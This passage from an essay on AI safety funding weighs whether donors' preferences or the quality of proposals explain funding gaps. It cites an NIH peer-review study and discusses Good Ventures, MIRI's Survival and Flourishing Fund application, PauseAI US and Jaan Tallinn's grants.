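A topic may get little money because funders dislike it or because the proposals are weak. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) shows how one might tell the difference. Li and Agha followed more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 and found that projects with better reviewer scores had better results, even after allowing for the applicant's record and institution, so reviewers were detecting something about quality. The study covered only funded proposals, and outsiders can't run even this limited test on AI safety funding because the funders don't publish their scores.

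Two of Good Ventures' funding choices reveal its donors' preferences, because the quality of the applicants was roughly constant. It has declined conservative policy groups that its own advisers rated highly, and it refused to fund research on digital minds only from 2024 to 2025. The field's merits had probably changed less than the donors' preferences.

The other case is MIRI's 2025 application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Freedom Track's evaluators gave MIRI about 34 times as much as the Main Track's evaluators did. MIRI's leaders sat on the Main Track, which may have made their colleagues reluctant to support it, but the gap is still very large.

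Funders' influence on campaigns for a pause in AI development is harder to judge. *A genealogy of AI safety* doesn't include public campaigning among its main topics, so its dataset cannot show how much money pause campaigners received. Coefficient may have turned down PauseAI US for Anthropic's sake, as Holly Elmore claims, or because it expected such a campaign to fail or provoke a backlash.

The worry about a backlash is plausible. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a violent attack that PauseAI condemned "unequivocally". The article criticises insiders for raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear into political action. That is an argument for funding more public campaigning.

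Tallinn's giving suggests that a donor's views affect what gets funded. He favours speed limits on AI development, and MIRI, which wants to stop frontier development, was among the largest recipients in his 2025 round. Donors with different beliefs have thus supported different kinds of work, as one would expect if they select groups whose views are close to their own. Tallinn has far less to give than Coefficient, however, so a group that appeals only to him can survive but will find it hard to grow as fast as its rivals.
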